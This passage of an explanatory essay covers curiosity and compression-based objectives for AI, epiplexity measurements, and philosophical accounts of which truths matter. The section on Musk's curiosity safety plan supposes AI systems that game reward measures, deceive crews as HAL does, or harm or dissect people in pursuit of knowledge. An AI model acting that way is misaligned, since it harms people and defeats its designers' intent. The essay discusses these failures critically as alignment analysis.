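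Much real learning consists of closing such gaps, so refusing to reward an agent for closing them would be a poor solution. The million digits of pi have a short program whether or not anyone has found it, and the theorems that mathematicians prove already follow from their axioms. A program for pi is useful for many other problems, whereas a seed describes only one sequence. Compression progress reflects this difference only if those other problems appear in the agent's history. By contrast, epiplexity, the measure that Finzi and colleagues propose, treats pseudorandom data as almost entirely noise for an observer without the computing power to find the seed.

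### Weighting what the agent compresses

Looks's own remedy is weighted compression progress, in which a designer decides in advance how much each kind of data matters. He describes it in words, but one way to write it is

*r* = sum over *i* of *w*ᵢ · *s*ᵢ,

where *s*ᵢ is the number of bits the agent saves on data of kind *i* and *w*ᵢ is the weight for that kind. Pseudorandom sequences would have a weight of zero, while books and images of human faces would have positive weights. Looks calls this less elegant than the original principle but perhaps more practical.

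He thinks human curiosity already has such weights. People care about faces and relationships to begin with, and he argues that even music and mathematics are worth compressing only because they grow out of bodily experience. He says people also differ from the formal score because they tend to overvalue immediate rewards, so they may rush through an experience and spoil it. They therefore prefer experiences that limit how fast they can make discoveries, even if a more patient agent could get a higher total from something else.

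One objection is that the weights now contain the value judgments. Suppose an agent can save a million bits on encrypted streams or a thousand bits on medical records. Without weights, it will choose the streams. It will choose the records if their weight is more than a thousand times larger, but then the designer has made the decision. The score was supposed to distinguish valuable knowledge from trivial knowledge without that help. Compression is still useful, because a designer who can say only that medicine matters more than ciphers needs a way for the agent to find out which medical data it can learn from.

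It is also difficult to choose weights that reliably favour valuable learning. If images of faces have a high weight, the agent can earn a high score by building a device that encrypts computer-generated faces. A designer who gives zero weight to data that seem worthless may exclude an important discovery. In the 1960s Arno Penzias and Robert Wilson investigated a persistent hiss in a radio antenna, which turned out to be radiation left over from the early universe.

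### Curiosity as a safety plan

Elon Musk has proposed curiosity as a way to make advanced AI safe. When he introduced his company xAI in July 2023, Fortune (2023) reported that he wanted to build an artificial general intelligence whose purpose was "just trying to understand the universe". He argued that a maximally curious AI would favour humanity because a universe with people in it is more interesting than one without them, just as Earth is more interesting than Mars (quoted in Scott Alexander, *Contra The xAI Alignment Plan*, Astral Codex Ten, 2023). He preferred this to programming an AI with morality, which raises the question of whose morality to use, and he worried that an AI trained to be good might flip into the opposite.

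Musk still holds this view. In a 2026 interview on the Dwarkesh Podcast, he said that a mission to understand the universe implies wanting to see how humanity develops, though he called these outcomes probable, not certain. He offers no experiment to support the view. The News International's *Why Elon Musk believes guardrails or kill switches won't save humanity* quotes him saying "my intuition suggests that maximally curious AI is the safest AI".

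In October 2026 Musk told his biographer Walter Isaacson that truth-seeking and curiosity were the most important principles for making AI safe. Huxiu's *马斯克谈超级智能与具身智能* (2026), which carries a Chinese translation of the interview, summarises his view that a superintelligence will treat people as people treat chimpanzees in a nature reserve, watching from a distance without trying to rule them. Musk also proposed that companies ask their rivals to test each new model before its release, according to TRT Haber's *Musk, gelecekte yapay zekanın kendi kendini kontrol edeceğini söyledi*.

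The argument's main weakness is that it compares people with rocks. The podcast's host, Dwarkesh Patel, asked Musk why an AI would not prefer to turn people into something more interesting. Musk answered that wiping out humanity would provide material for only a tiny number of additional robots, all much alike, and would destroy the chance to see how humanity might evolve. In *On Dwarkesh Patel's 2026 Podcast With Elon Musk*, Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi, 2026) replied that an AI that wanted variety could make the robots different from one another, and that an AI that maximises something will compare humanity with every other use of the same resources.

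Musk has a point about irreversible loss, because a learner that doesn't yet know what it will want to study has a reason to keep anything it can't recreate, especially if keeping it takes a tiny share of its resources. But this is a reason to preserve information about people, and detailed records or a small captive population might preserve it just as well as a free and prosperous society.

Alexander points out that scientists are curious about fruit flies, and that their curiosity usually harms the flies. A curious AI might find human suffering as interesting as human happiness, and keep half of humanity miserable as a control group. It might dissect a few thousand people and study the rest in simulation. It might also lose interest in people. Scientists have raised colonies of contented rats, learned what happens, and gone back to less pleasant experiments. The progress scores also lead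 an agent to lose interest, because the reward for studying a subject falls to zero once the agent has learned all it can.

The outcome also depends on how the designers define curiosity. Suppose the AI's goal is to know the position of every atom in the solar system. Alexander notes that it could achieve this by emptying the solar system, because there would then be no atoms to locate. Mowshowitz makes a similar point about Musk's hope that an AI would want to know where humanity is going, since that question is easiest to answer if humanity goes nowhere. An AI that seeks complexity might replace people with random noise. Alexander suspects that under most formal definitions of curiosity, the highest score would go to something people would find very boring. Yudkowsky's device is an example for compression progress.

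A designer could avoid these outcomes by giving a high weight to data about people and a higher weight to data about people living freely. The AI would then protect people because the designer had decided that they matter. Musk would face his original question in another form, since someone would have to choose the weights.

Musk's other principle, truth-seeking, leaves the same question open. *maximal curiousity is not useful*, a post on the forum LessWrong, distinguishes valuing truth as a means to other goals from valuing it for itself. In the first case, the AI's other goals determine what it does with the truth. Patel raised the example of scientists in Nazi Germany and the Soviet Union, who discovered truths about physics while working for murderous governments. Musk replied that they had been stuck in systems they could not escape and did not necessarily believe in. That may be a fair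 defence of some of the scientists, but in making it Musk concedes that being right about physics did not prevent the harm.

The two sides also disagree about the lesson of *2001: A Space Odyssey*. The ship's computer, HAL, has orders to take the astronauts to a monolith without telling them about it, and decides to deliver them dead. Musk concludes that nobody should make an AI lie. Mowshowitz thinks HAL did what its makers asked for instead of what they wanted. An agent that is told to learn and responds by encrypting rows of 1s does the same.

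A separate objection is that nobody knows how to reliably give an AI a chosen goal. An AI that explores jungles and sends probes to distant moons during training may seem curious in the right way, but still be pursuing one of the definitions above that leads to disaster once it becomes powerful. Yudkowsky and Nate Soares make the same objection in *More on Some of the Plans We Critiqued in the Book*, an online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They cite an incident in which xAI told its chatbot Grok not to avoid politically incorrect claims it could back up, and Grok called itself "MechaHitler" and made antisemitic accusations.

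The incident is good evidence that instructions can have unintended effects. It is much weaker evidence about Musk's plan, because Grok was a chatbot following a prompt and nobody had trained it to maximise curiosity. Yudkowsky and Soares also argue that the plan would be fatal if it succeeded. Happy, free people are not an efficient means of discovering truths, so an AI that cared about truth above everything else would use the resources they need to discover truths more efficiently.

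Musk considers the plan the best available option partly because he believes people cannot control an AI vastly more intelligent than they are. Rob Bensinger, whose reply Mowshowitz quotes, says governments could instead ban the development of such systems. Alexander would rather start with an AI that follows orders. Its owner could order it to be curious, then order it to stop if it began dissecting people. Alexander appreciates that Musk doesn't want to be a dictator, but points out that Musk would still choose the AI's goal and have no way to take it back.

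## Measuring structure apart from noise

Yudkowsky's encryption device yields high compression progress because that measure counts every bit the agent saves, whatever those bits describe. A designer could instead count only the bits that describe a pattern, which number at most a few hundred for each of the device's streams. Mathematicians proposed measures of structure in the 1980s, but defined them for an observer with unlimited computing time, and nobody can prove that any particular object scores highly on them. In January 2026 Finzi and colleagues proposed epiplexity, a measure that limits the observer's computing time and that researchers can estimate from an ordinary training run.

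### Sophistication

Sophistication, which Moshe Koppel introduced in 1988, is the part of a string's shortest description that records structure rather than noise. To find it, you first specify a set of strings that share the string's pattern, then say which member of the set it is. The information in the first step counts as structure, and the information in the second counts as noise.

In the simplest of several versions, the sophistication of a string *x* is

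soph(*x*) = min over *S* of { K(*S*) : K(*x* | *S*) > log₂|*S*| − *c* }.

Here *S* is a set of strings that contains *x*, |*S*| is the number of strings in it, and K(*S*) is the length of the shortest program that lists them. K(*x* | *S*) is the length of the shortest program that outputs *x* given *S* as input. Giving a member's position in the list always identifies it, and takes about log₂|*S*| bits. The condition requires that no other description of *x* given *S* is more than *c* bits shorter, where *c* is a small allowance, so *x* has no further pattern that sets it apart from the rest of the set.

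Suppose someone flips a coin 500,000 times and writes each result twice, which gives a million digits made of 00s and 11s. A very short program can list all strings of a million digits, and specifying a position in that list takes a million bits. But 500,000 bits are enough to specify this string, so the set of all strings fails the test because it doesn't capture the doubling. The set of all strings with doubled digits passes, since a position in it takes 500,000 bits and no shorter description would specify the string. The program that lists this set is only slightly longer, so the string's sophistication is perhaps a hundred bits.

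The three files from the first section all have low sophistication. For the coin flips, the set of all strings passes the test. For the alternating digits and for pi, we can use the set containing only the file itself, which a short program produces.

Mathematicians have proved that highly sophisticated strings exist, but they can't prove that any specific string is one. Any string passes the test as the only member of its own set, so its sophistication can't exceed its Kolmogorov complexity by more than a constant. A proof that a string has a sophistication of a million bits would therefore prove that its Kolmogorov complexity is about a million bits or more. Chaitin's incompleteness theorem rules out such proofs for any specific string above some limit. Finzi and colleagues say this limit is often no more than a few thousand bits. By comparison, the largest AI models store terabytes.

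Many things that look complicated may have a short description. Two fluids form intricate swirls as they mix, but a computer with unlimited time could reproduce the swirls from the laws of fluid dynamics and a suitable random starting state.

### Logical depth

In 1988, Charles Bennett proposed measuring the work it takes to produce a string. A string's logical depth is the number of steps taken by the fastest program that outputs it, among those at most a few bits longer than the shortest. Allowing a few extra bits prevents the depth from depending on an extremely slow program that happens to be one bit shorter than a fast one.

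The coin flips are shallow because their shortest program contains the digits and just prints them. The alternating file is also shallow. Pi is deeper because its program has to do a lot of arithmetic.

Later work showed that depth and sophistication are equivalent once one converts running times into program lengths. The conversion uses the busy beaver function, which gives the longest time that any program of a given length can run before it halts. This function grows faster than any function a computer can calculate. A program for pi might need billions of steps, but very short programs can run for far longer than that and still halt, so pi remains unsophisticated. By the same conversion, the shortest description of a highly sophisticated string would take so long to run that no real learner could use the structure that sophistication measures.

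Neither measure captures what looks random to an observer with limited time. An encrypted message looks like noise to anyone who intercepts it without the key, but an observer with unlimited time can try every key.

### Epiplexity

Finzi and colleagues start with the two-part code and add a time limit. Their definition applies to a source of data *X*, which produces different strings with different probabilities. In machine learning, each of those strings would usually be a whole dataset. The model is a program *P* that can do two things within *T* steps, calculate the probability of any given string and generate strings with those probabilities. The best such program is

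*P*\* = the *P* that minimises |*P*| + E[log₂(1/*P*(*X*))],

where |*P*| is the program's length in bits and E is the average over the strings that the source produces. If two programs tie, the shorter one wins. The epiplexity S and the time-bounded entropy H are the two parts of the resulting description:

S(*X*) = |*P*\*| and H(*X*) = E[log₂(1/*P*\*(*X*))].

Epiplexity is the length of the best model, and time-bounded entropy is the number of bits still needed to specify the data given that model. A file of coin flips has high entropy and almost no epiplexity, while a file of alternating digits has little of either. For photographs of animals, a long program that describes fur, legs and shadows can save more bits in specifying the pictures than the program itself takes up. If someone shuffles the pixels, the entropy is high and a complex model has nothing left to describe.

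How much counts as structure and how much as noise depends on the time limit. If an observer has enough time to calculate the digits of pi, the program that calculates them counts as structure, but an observer without enough time has to treat the digits as noise. A longer time limit never makes the total description longer, but it can move bits between structure and noise.

*Thermodynamic Limits of Physical Intelligence* (Takahashi and Hayashi, 2026) gives the word a second meaning, the number of bits that an agent's internal state carries about the hidden structure of its environment. This quantity is closer to what an agent knows, but measuring it requires a benchmark that supplies the hidden structure as a known variable.

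### Pseudorandom data and the revealed key

Cryptographers consider a pseudorandom generator secure if no polynomial-time program, meaning one whose running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the input's length, can tell its output from coin flips with more than a negligible advantage ε. Finzi and colleagues prove that for an observer with polynomial time, an output of *n* bits satisfies

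*n* − 2 − *n*ε < H ≤ *n* + *c* and S ≤ *c* + *n*ε,

where *c* is a constant. If the seed has 256 bits and the output a million, the ordinary entropy of the output is at most 256 bits, because the seed determines everything. The theorem concerns what happens as the seed grows, but in practice such an observer should find about a million bits of noise and almost no structure. The reason is that any model that made the output much easier to describe could also serve as a test for telling it from coin flips. Nobody has proved that secure generators exist, though modern cryptography relies on them.

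Adding a time limit to sophistication would not be enough. A program that contains the seed is short and runs quickly, so the output is simple even under time-limited Kolmogorov complexity.

This seems to deal with Yudkowsky's device. To an observer who doesn't know which key the device will use, its streams have an epiplexity close to zero. Revealing the keys adds little epiplexity, because a short program can then compute each stream by running the cipher. *Financial Epiplexity* (2026) describes a similar effect with simulated financial crises. A model given only the simulated prices may have to learn how forced sales and falling prices reinforce each other. If the model is also given the simulator's code, the epiplexity of the prices given that code can fall sharply.

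The answer changes if the data are one fixed string, which is a natural way to treat an agent's history because it happens only once. Suppose *X* is always the same million-digit stream, encrypted with the same 256-bit key. A program that contains the key can reproduce the stream exactly, so nothing is left as noise. The program is a few hundred bits long, far shorter than the stream, so it is the best model. The definition counts the whole program as structure, including the 256 random bits of the key. In general, a *k*-bit key adds about *k* bits of structure.

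The same key counts as noise under sophistication. An observer with unlimited time can list the streams that every possible key would produce, and the actual stream is a typical member of that set. A time-limited model can't do this, because it would have to search through the keys to give the stream the right probability without containing the key.

A score of 256 bits is much less than the nearly one million that compression progress would give. But the agent can run the device again, and a thousand fixed streams with different keys would contain about 256,000 bits of so-called structure. If the data also include the keys, this structure nearly disappears. A short program can then calculate the streams from the keys, with the keys counted as noise. This description is about as long in total as one that puts the keys in the program, so the preference for shorter programs selects it. The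 score therefore depends on what the designer counts as the agent's data.

The definition also ignores the computation needed to find the best program. It limits how long the program may run, and a program that already contains the key runs quickly. A fixed stream therefore has the same epiplexity before and after the agent sees the key, even if no feasible search could have found the key. Epiplexity describes what the best model would contain, which may be far more than any actual learner has discovered. In their experiments, Finzi and colleagues count training time toward the limit. Ordinary training would not discover a secure key, so with this method the stream would probably be measured as noise.

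### Estimating structure from a loss curve

Proving that any source has high epiplexity is difficult. Finzi and colleagues show that if one-way functions exist, which are easy to calculate but hard to reverse, then some sources have epiplexity that grows at least as fast as the logarithm of the data's length. This lower bound is small, since the base-2 logarithm of a million is only about 20, and the proof doesn't identify the sources. The evidence for large amounts of structure in real data therefore comes from measurement.

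Since nobody can search through all programs, the researchers consider only neural networks. Counting the bits in a network's stored weights would overstate what it has learned, especially if the network is large and has seen little data. They estimate how much information training has added instead:

S ≈ sum over *i* of [ log₂(1/*P*ᵢ(*Z*ᵢ)) − log₂(1/*P*ₘ(*Z*ᵢ)) ],

where *Z*ᵢ is the *i*th piece of training data, *P*ᵢ is the network just before it trains on that piece, and *P*ₘ is the network at the end of training. Each logarithm is a loss, the number of bits the network needs to encode the data. On a graph of the loss over time, the sum is the area between the curve and its final level.

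Suppose a language model's loss falls steadily from 10 bits per token to 4 over a million tokens (a token is a word or part of a word). On average it is 3 bits above its final level, so the estimate is 3 million bits. If the data are random, the loss never falls and the estimate is zero. If they are very simple, the loss drops almost at once and the estimate is small. Each term in the sum is the current error minus the error that will remain at the end of training, which is also the reward Bhaskara and Wang proposed for a curious agent. The estimate therefore equals the total reward an agent would collect under their scheme if it knew the final errors.

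A single training run is not enough, because the definition requires the best model. The researchers vary the size of the network and the amount of training, and look for the shortest total description that a given amount of computation allows. The method is still not rigorous. It subtracts one upper bound from another, so the result can be too high or too low, and it doesn't guarantee a program that meets the time limit.

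A more careful method trains a student network on samples from a teacher network and counts the bits needed to specify those samples to the student. This usually takes two to ten times as long as estimating from the loss curve. The loss-curve estimate is typically several times higher, but the two methods often rank datasets similarly. The estimates are therefore more useful for comparing datasets than for measuring how many bits of structure one contains.

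### Automata and hidden digits

Cellular automata can show how simple rules produce structure. Finzi and colleagues used rows of cells, each containing 0 or 1. A cell's next value depends only on its current value and those of its two neighbours, so there are only 256 possible rules. The researchers trained language models to predict what a random row of 64 cells would become after 48 steps, using 100 million tokens of data for each of three rules.

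Rule 15 produces repeating patterns, which the models learned almost immediately, so both epiplexity and entropy were low. Under rule 30 the loss never fell, and the data looked like pure noise. Rule 54 produces complicated but partly predictable patterns. The loss kept falling slowly, and the estimated epiplexity was much higher than for the other rules. Kolmogorov complexity would hardly distinguish the three, because their programs are about the same length.

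The structure under rule 54 exists only for an observer without enough time to apply the rule 48 times. Such an observer has to learn which patterns move and what happens when they collide. The researchers compared networks that predicted the last row directly with networks that worked out the rows in between. With less computation, direct prediction did better, and its epiplexity rose as computation increased. Beyond a certain amount, the step-by-step networks suddenly did better and epiplexity dropped sharply, probably because these networks had learned the rule itself.

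This would be awkward if epiplexity were an agent's objective. An agent that finds a simple law behind many complicated patterns can replace a long model with a short one, which would lower its score, whereas compression progress would reward the discovery. Finzi and colleagues think such reversals are uncommon in natural data, where the simplest programs would need an unrealistic amount of computation.

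In another experiment, predicting the data required more knowledge than producing them. The researchers compare this to a murder mystery, an example from Ilya Sutskever. The author can choose the murderer first and then write the clues, but a reader who predicts the name has to work it out from the clues. In the experiment, the researchers applied rule 30 four times to a random row of 32 digits. The models received the starting row with the first *h* digits missing and had to predict the final row.

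There are 2ʰ ways to fill in the missing digits, so even a perfect predictor has a loss of *h* bits. The models' loss converged to that value, but the computation needed to reach it grew exponentially with *h*, as it would if they were trying every possibility. As long as *h* was small enough for the models to learn the task, hiding digits increased the epiplexity.

An easier version used sequences of 512 symbols, with eight possible symbols, in which the probability of the next symbol depended on the current one. The models received tables of these probabilities with none, some or all of the entries missing. Epiplexity was higher when some entries were missing than when none or all were. With a partial table, a model had to learn both to use the probabilities it had and to estimate the others from the sequence.

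### Chess, text and images

The order of the data can also affect how much a model learns. Finzi and colleagues trained models on chess games from the website Lichess, written in one of two formats. The first gave the moves and then the final board, which can be worked out by following the moves. The second gave the final board first, so the model had to predict the moves that led to it. This reverse order produced higher entropy and epiplexity, though the difference disappeared when the models had little computation.

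The researchers then trained both groups further on two new tasks. The groups did equally well at chess puzzles, but the models trained in reverse order were significantly more accurate at judging which side was ahead and by how much. A trainer who compared only the original losses would have preferred the other models. The result supports the idea that learning more structure helps with new tasks, although it helped with only one of the two here.

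The researchers compared web text, chess games and small images, using models of up to 160 million parameters trained on at most 5 billion tokens. Text had the highest epiplexity, followed by chess. Images contained the most total information but the least structure. More than 99% of their information was random, such as the exact values of pixels. Even in text, structure made up a tiny fraction of the total information.

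The researchers also used published formulas for how loss falls with scale to estimate the epiplexity of a trillion tokens, assuming about as much computation as went into training Llama 3 70B. Text again had the highest epiplexity and images the lowest. Converting the images into tokens that represent larger visual features greatly increased their epiplexity, so the result depends on the encoding as well as the images.

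Finzi and colleagues suggest that these differences help explain why training on text improves performance on so many other tasks, while training on images usually doesn't. That is plausible, but text and images differ in many other ways. Jiang and colleagues provided a closer test in 2025, when they trained models of 1.3 billion parameters on 125 billion tokens of text. Their method gave more weight to the parts of the data on which loss was falling fastest. It outperformed ordinary sampling on a set of seven tasks, and Finzi and colleagues later found from the loss curves that it also produced higher epiplexity. Both groups of models learned from the same collection of text, so this is better evidence that the measure can help choose training data. It is less clear whether epiplexity would work as an objective, since Jiang and colleagues had not tried to maximise it.

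### Training a system to seek structure

Some researchers have made learnable structure the goal of training. *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence* (2024) gives an early definition and illustrates it with a student reading another laboratory's papers. The work is novel to the student if, for any future paper, an even later one would be more surprising. It is learnable if reading the earlier papers helps the student predict the current one. White noise is not learnable, and papers that repeat old results are not novel. Novelty and learnability, like epiplexity, depend on the observer.

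According to ynet's *פריצת הדרך הישראלית שעשויה לשנות את עולם ה-AI*, researchers at Tel Aviv University and Stanford University trained two models from scratch without any outside data. The first model writes short programs that produce sequences of symbols, and the second learns to predict the next symbol. The first receives feedback on how much its sequences help the second learn. Some of the sequences contained Fibonacci numbers, in which each number is the sum of the two before it. The second model got better at predicting text, images, music and DNA, none of which it had trained on, so it probably learned more than the quirks of the first model's programs. Yoav Levine, who supervised the work, calls it a proof of concept with small models.

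*Intelligence from Learnable Novelty* (Yanbo Zhang and Michael Levin, 2026) treats intelligence as the pursuit of novelty that an observer can learn, and uses epiplexity as a training signal. Estimating epiplexity normally requires a whole training run, which is too slow to guide each small adjustment of a network, so Zhang and Levin replaced the estimate with a formula computed from one batch of data.

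Vivekananda, Bettadapura and Subramanian (2026), in *Compositional Objectives*, apply the method to images. A network called the encoder turns each image into a list of numbers, its representation. A separate observer, which never changes, calculates its own features from the same image using random weights. The computer then fits a linear formula that predicts the encoder's numbers from the observer's features, with a penalty for large coefficients. The score is

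score = ½ · sum over *j* of log₂(1 + η*s*ⱼ²),

where *s*ⱼ is the strength of the fitted formula in the *j*th independent direction (its singular values) and η is a fixed positive constant. Training adjusts the encoder to raise this score.

The logarithm favours representations that spread their strength over many directions. Suppose η is 1 and the squared strengths add up to 8. The score is ½ log₂ 9, or about 1.6, if all the strength is in one direction, and 4 if it is spread evenly over eight. Vivekananda and colleagues prove that for a fixed total, an even spread over as many directions as possible always scores highest, but they do not show that training keeps the total fixed.

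They also prove that two representations can have the same score even if one is perfect for a task and the other is useless. Their proof uses three independent coin flips, which we can imagine as whether a photographed mushroom is poisonous, whether the photograph was taken in the morning or the afternoon, and whether the photographer used a tripod. The observer sees all three. One encoder records toxicity and time of day, and another records time of day and tripod use. Each records two independent facts with equal strength, so their scores are equal. But a classifier can identify every poisonous mushroom from the first encoder's output, while it can only guess from the second's.

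Vivekananda and colleagues then trained encoders without labels on about 1.28 million photographs from ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled images. They compared the original score with a version whose observer saw only partly covered copies of each image. They also tested a compositional objective, which gives the observer information about how the partial views relate to one another. This objective rewards the encoder for producing numbers that the observer can predict. To measure usefulness, they froze each encoder and trained a simple classifier on its output.

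| Training objective | Classification accuracy | Effective number of directions (of 192) | Reduction in prediction error on new images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original score, whole images | 3.19% | 39 | not reported |
| Original score, partial views | 7.02% | 175 | 18.6% |
| Compositional objective | 3.30% | 27 | 83.5% |

Partial views more than doubled the accuracy. The compositional objective made the representation much more predictable but no more useful for classification. The encoder with the widest spread did best on most of the classification tests, but not at recognising textures or answering questions about how objects relate to one another. The differences on those tests were small.

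All the accuracies are low, though random guessing among ImageNet's thousand categories would be right only 0.1% of the time. Each method was trained only twice, for just ten passes through the images. Switching to partial views also changed other aspects of the images and the score, so the experiment does not show which change caused the improvement. All three researchers work for Kubo Technologies. The proof doesn't depend on the experiment, and a reader can check it with a few lines of algebra.

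Changing what the observer sees also changes the outcome of the proof. If the observer can see the poison and the time of day but not the tripod, the useful representation scores twice as high as the useless one. But a designer would need to know already that tripods don't matter in order to leave the tripod out.

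## Which truths are worth knowing

A designer who leaves the tripod out of the observer's view has judged that facts about tripods don't matter. Philosophers disagree about whether the aim of finding the truth is enough to explain such judgements. If it is, a system could learn to prefer important truths by learning as much truth as it can. Otherwise, someone has to tell the system what its knowledge is for.

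### Trivial truths

Ernest Sosa argued in *For the love of truth* (2001) that we don't value truths indiscriminately. You could spend an afternoon at the beach counting grains of sand and learn a number nobody knew before, but few people would think the afternoon well spent. If inquiry aimed only at truth, the count should be worth something, and a longer count should be worth more.

Treanor (2012), in *Trivial Truths and the Aim of Inquiry*, collects other versions of the argument. William Alston remarked that someone who wanted only to collect as many truths as possible could do no better than memorise telephone directories. Michael DePaul compared the beliefs that make up a well-established scientific theory and its evidence with an equal number of true beliefs about simple sums and one's own passing thoughts. He suspected that most of us would call the scientific beliefs better, and concluded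 that truth is not the only thing that makes beliefs worth having. Grimm (2008), in *Epistemic Goals and Epistemic Values*, asks whether someone who declines to spend an evening memorising the phone book for Topeka, Kansas, has missed an opportunity.

Susan Haack added that truths are much easier to get if they can be trivial. This would be a serious problem for a system trained to maximise its number of true beliefs, since training would reward it for collecting trivial ones, such as the entries in a phone book.

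### Interests and purposes

Alston's solution was to limit the aim of inquiry to true beliefs "about matters that are of interest or importance to us".

The philosopher Philip Kitcher developed this answer in detail, comparing scientific theories to maps. An underground railway map and a walking map include different details, and which is better depends on the traveller. Kitcher argued that the significance of a truth likewise depends on people's interests and isn't fixed by nature. A question is significant because people need the answer, are curious about it, or would find it helpful for another question they care about. He asked what people would choose to investigate after informed discussion with one another, rather than simply deferring to whatever they happen to want.

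Kitcher's answer explains how a truth can stop being trivial. The amount of sand in a shoe is trivial until a detective wants to know whether its owner was on the beach. But a learner can't use this answer until someone tells it which interests to serve.

Decision theory has an exact version for practical interests. Suppose you have to choose an action and could do an experiment first. The value of the experiment is

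V = E[ max over *a* of E(*u*(*a*) | result) ] − max over *a* of E(*u*(*a*)),

where *a* is an action, *u*(*a*) is how good its outcome would be, and E is the average over what you think might happen. V is how much better you expect to do by choosing after you see the result. According to a theorem that I. J. Good published in 1967, V is never negative if the experiment costs nothing, and it is positive only if some result could change your choice.

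Suppose one drug cures only patients with a certain gene, another cures only patients without it, and half of all patients have the gene. A doctor who has to guess will cure half of them. A genetic test would let the doctor cure them all, so it is worth half a cure per patient. Counting the grains of sand in the hospital's flowerpots is worth nothing, because it wouldn't change any prescription.

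David Miller, a philosopher of science, objected that researchers often collect evidence when no decision depends on it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Truthlikeness* (2001) gives the example of the Higgs boson, a particle that physicists spent billions of dollars looking for. The discovery may turn out to have practical uses, but few people would say it was worthwhile only for that reason. One could count curiosity as an interest, as Kitcher did, and include it in *u*. But then someone has to decide how much satisfying curiosity about the Higgs boson is worth compared with satisfying curiosity about sand, which the formula was supposed to help decide.

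### How much truth a sentence contains

Treanor thinks the argument from trivial truths is mistaken, and that we can show this without appealing to interests. Suppose Affan has two children, a girl and a boy. Knowing about both is better than knowing only about the girl. This doesn't show that we care about something besides truth, because a sentence that mentions both children contains more truth. Perhaps a sentence about how stars form also contains more truth than one about the distance between two grains of sand.

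Treanor points out that grammar is a poor guide to content. The two sentences seem equal because each looks like a single truth, but one sentence can contain more than another. Bertrand Russell observed that "Socrates is dead" combines two statements, that Socrates was alive and that he is not alive now. Someone who knows that John is a bachelor knows more than someone who knows only that he is male, though each fact takes one short sentence. Treanor compares counting sentences to measuring whisky by the number of swigs it takes to empty the bottle, though sentences vary much more in content than swigs do in size.

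This is a good reply to DePaul, whose two sets of beliefs are equal only in number. It doesn't show that important truths are larger, and Treanor grants that truth may turn out not to be the only goal of inquiry. To settle whether important truths are larger, we would need to measure how much truth a sentence contains. Another paper, Treanor's *Truth and Epistemic Value*, opens with a note in which Wittgenstein insists that such a measure must exist.

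Counting bits, an obvious way to measure how much a truth is worth knowing, ranks a phone book above a theory of how stars form. If a directory lists 100,000 seven-digit numbers that follow no pattern, the numbers alone contain about 2.3 million bits. The sentence "stars are formed when massive clouds of molecular hydrogen collapse due to gravity" takes up fewer than a thousand bits as ordinary text. Treanor could fairly answer that the length of a text doesn't measure its content, and that the theory has consequences for billions of stars. A natural next step is to measure a theory by its consequences, which Karl Popper had already tried.

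### Popper's definition of closeness to the truth

Popper believed that scientific theories are probably all false, and that science nevertheless makes progress. He therefore needed a sense in which one false theory could be better than another. He wanted to be able to say, for instance, that Einstein's theory of gravity is a better approximation to the truth than Newton's, even if Einstein's is not true either. In 1963 he proposed that a theory A is closer to the truth than a theory B if

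- every true consequence of B is also a consequence of A, and
- every false consequence of A is also a consequence of B,

as long as A has at least one extra true consequence or B has at least one extra false one.

In 1974 Pavel Tichý and David Miller independently proved that, under this definition, no false theory is closer to the truth than another. *Why Popper's definition of truthlikeness fails* (Oddie and Cevolani, 2022) gives a short version of the proof, which we can illustrate with an example about the weather.

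Suppose it is hot, rainy and windy. Ann believes it is cold, rainy and windy, and Bob believes it is cold, dry and windy. Bob has made Ann's mistake and one more, so Ann ought to be closer to the truth.

Ann's belief has a true consequence that Bob's lacks, "it is rainy". It also has the false consequence "it is cold". Together these give "it is rainy and cold", which is false and follows from Ann's belief but not from Bob's. Because of this extra falsehood, Ann's belief can't be closer to the truth than Bob's under Popper's definition. The same is true of any false theory with an extra true consequence, because joining that truth to one of the theory's falsehoods makes an extra falsehood.

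Ann avoids one of Bob's falsehoods, "it is dry", but this doesn't make her closer to the truth either, because she loses a truth by avoiding it. Bob's belief implies "if it is cold, then it is dry". Logicians count an if-then statement as true whenever the "if" part is false, and it isn't cold, so this consequence is true. It doesn't follow from Ann's belief, because she thinks it is cold and rainy. Again, this happens with any two false theories.

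Counting gives the same result. Three yes-or-no features allow eight kinds of weather, so there are 2⁸ = 256 different claims one can make about which of the eight occurs. A forecast that specifies all three features implies 128 of these claims. If the forecast is wrong, 64 of those 128 are true and 64 are false, whether it gets one feature wrong or all three.

The definition also implies that no false theory, not even Newton's mechanics, is closer to the truth than an empty truth such as "either it is rainy or it isn't", because an empty truth has no false consequences. Comparing only the true consequences, as Popper was tempted to do, would let you improve the false claim that there are nine planets by adding that they are all made of green cheese, since a stronger claim has more true consequences as well as more false ones. A system trained on that score could raise it by adding more false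 claims to a false answer.

According to Mapping Ignorance's *Closer to the truth (2)* (2025), Popper responded to the theorem by saying that science didn't need a precise definition of truthlikeness. He had already written in 1972 that there could be no criterion for applying the idea, just as there is none for truth (quoted in Johansson's *In Defense of the Notion of Truthlikeness*, 2016). This position may be enough for a philosopher who wants to talk about progress without contradiction, but it doesn't help anyone who needs a score.

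### Counting mistakes

Tichý suggested measuring how similar a theory's picture of the world is to the actual world. In the weather example, one can simply count the features that a forecast gets wrong, which gives 1 for Ann and 2 for Bob. If a claim leaves some features open, one option is to average over all the possibilities it allows:

*d*(A) = (1/*n*) · sum over *w* in A of errors(*w*),

where *w* is a kind of weather that A allows, *n* is the number of them, and errors(*w*) is the number of features in which *w* differs from the actual weather. "Hot and rainy" allows a windy day and a still one, so its distance from the truth is 0.5. The empty truth allows all eight kinds and has a distance of 1.5. A forecast of a hot, rainy and still day is false, but its distance is only 1, so it ranks above the empty truth.

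A learner scored this way can lose points by learning something true. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia, there are eight planets, but you believe there are either 7 or 100, so your average distance from the truth is 46.5. When you learn that there are more than 7, you conclude that there are 100, and your distance rises to 92. You reasoned well from what you believed, but a trainer who rewarded each step toward the truth would penalise you.

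Other formulas handle some examples better, though two of the best-known alternatives also penalise the learner here. Philosophers have not agreed on which formula to use. Oddie (2013), in *The content, consequence and likeness approaches to verisimilitude*, proved that a strong version of the similarity approach can't also satisfy the demands of Popper's approach without becoming trivial in the same way.

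Miller raised a deeper objection, that the ranking depends on the words used to describe the weather. We can call a day "Minnesotan" if it is either hot and rainy or cold and dry, and "Arizonan" if it is either hot and windy or cold and still. Anyone who knows whether a day is hot, Minnesotan and Arizonan can work out whether it is rainy and windy, so the new vocabulary can describe the same days. In this vocabulary, the actual day is hot, Minnesotan and Arizonan, and Ann's forecast is wrong about all three features.

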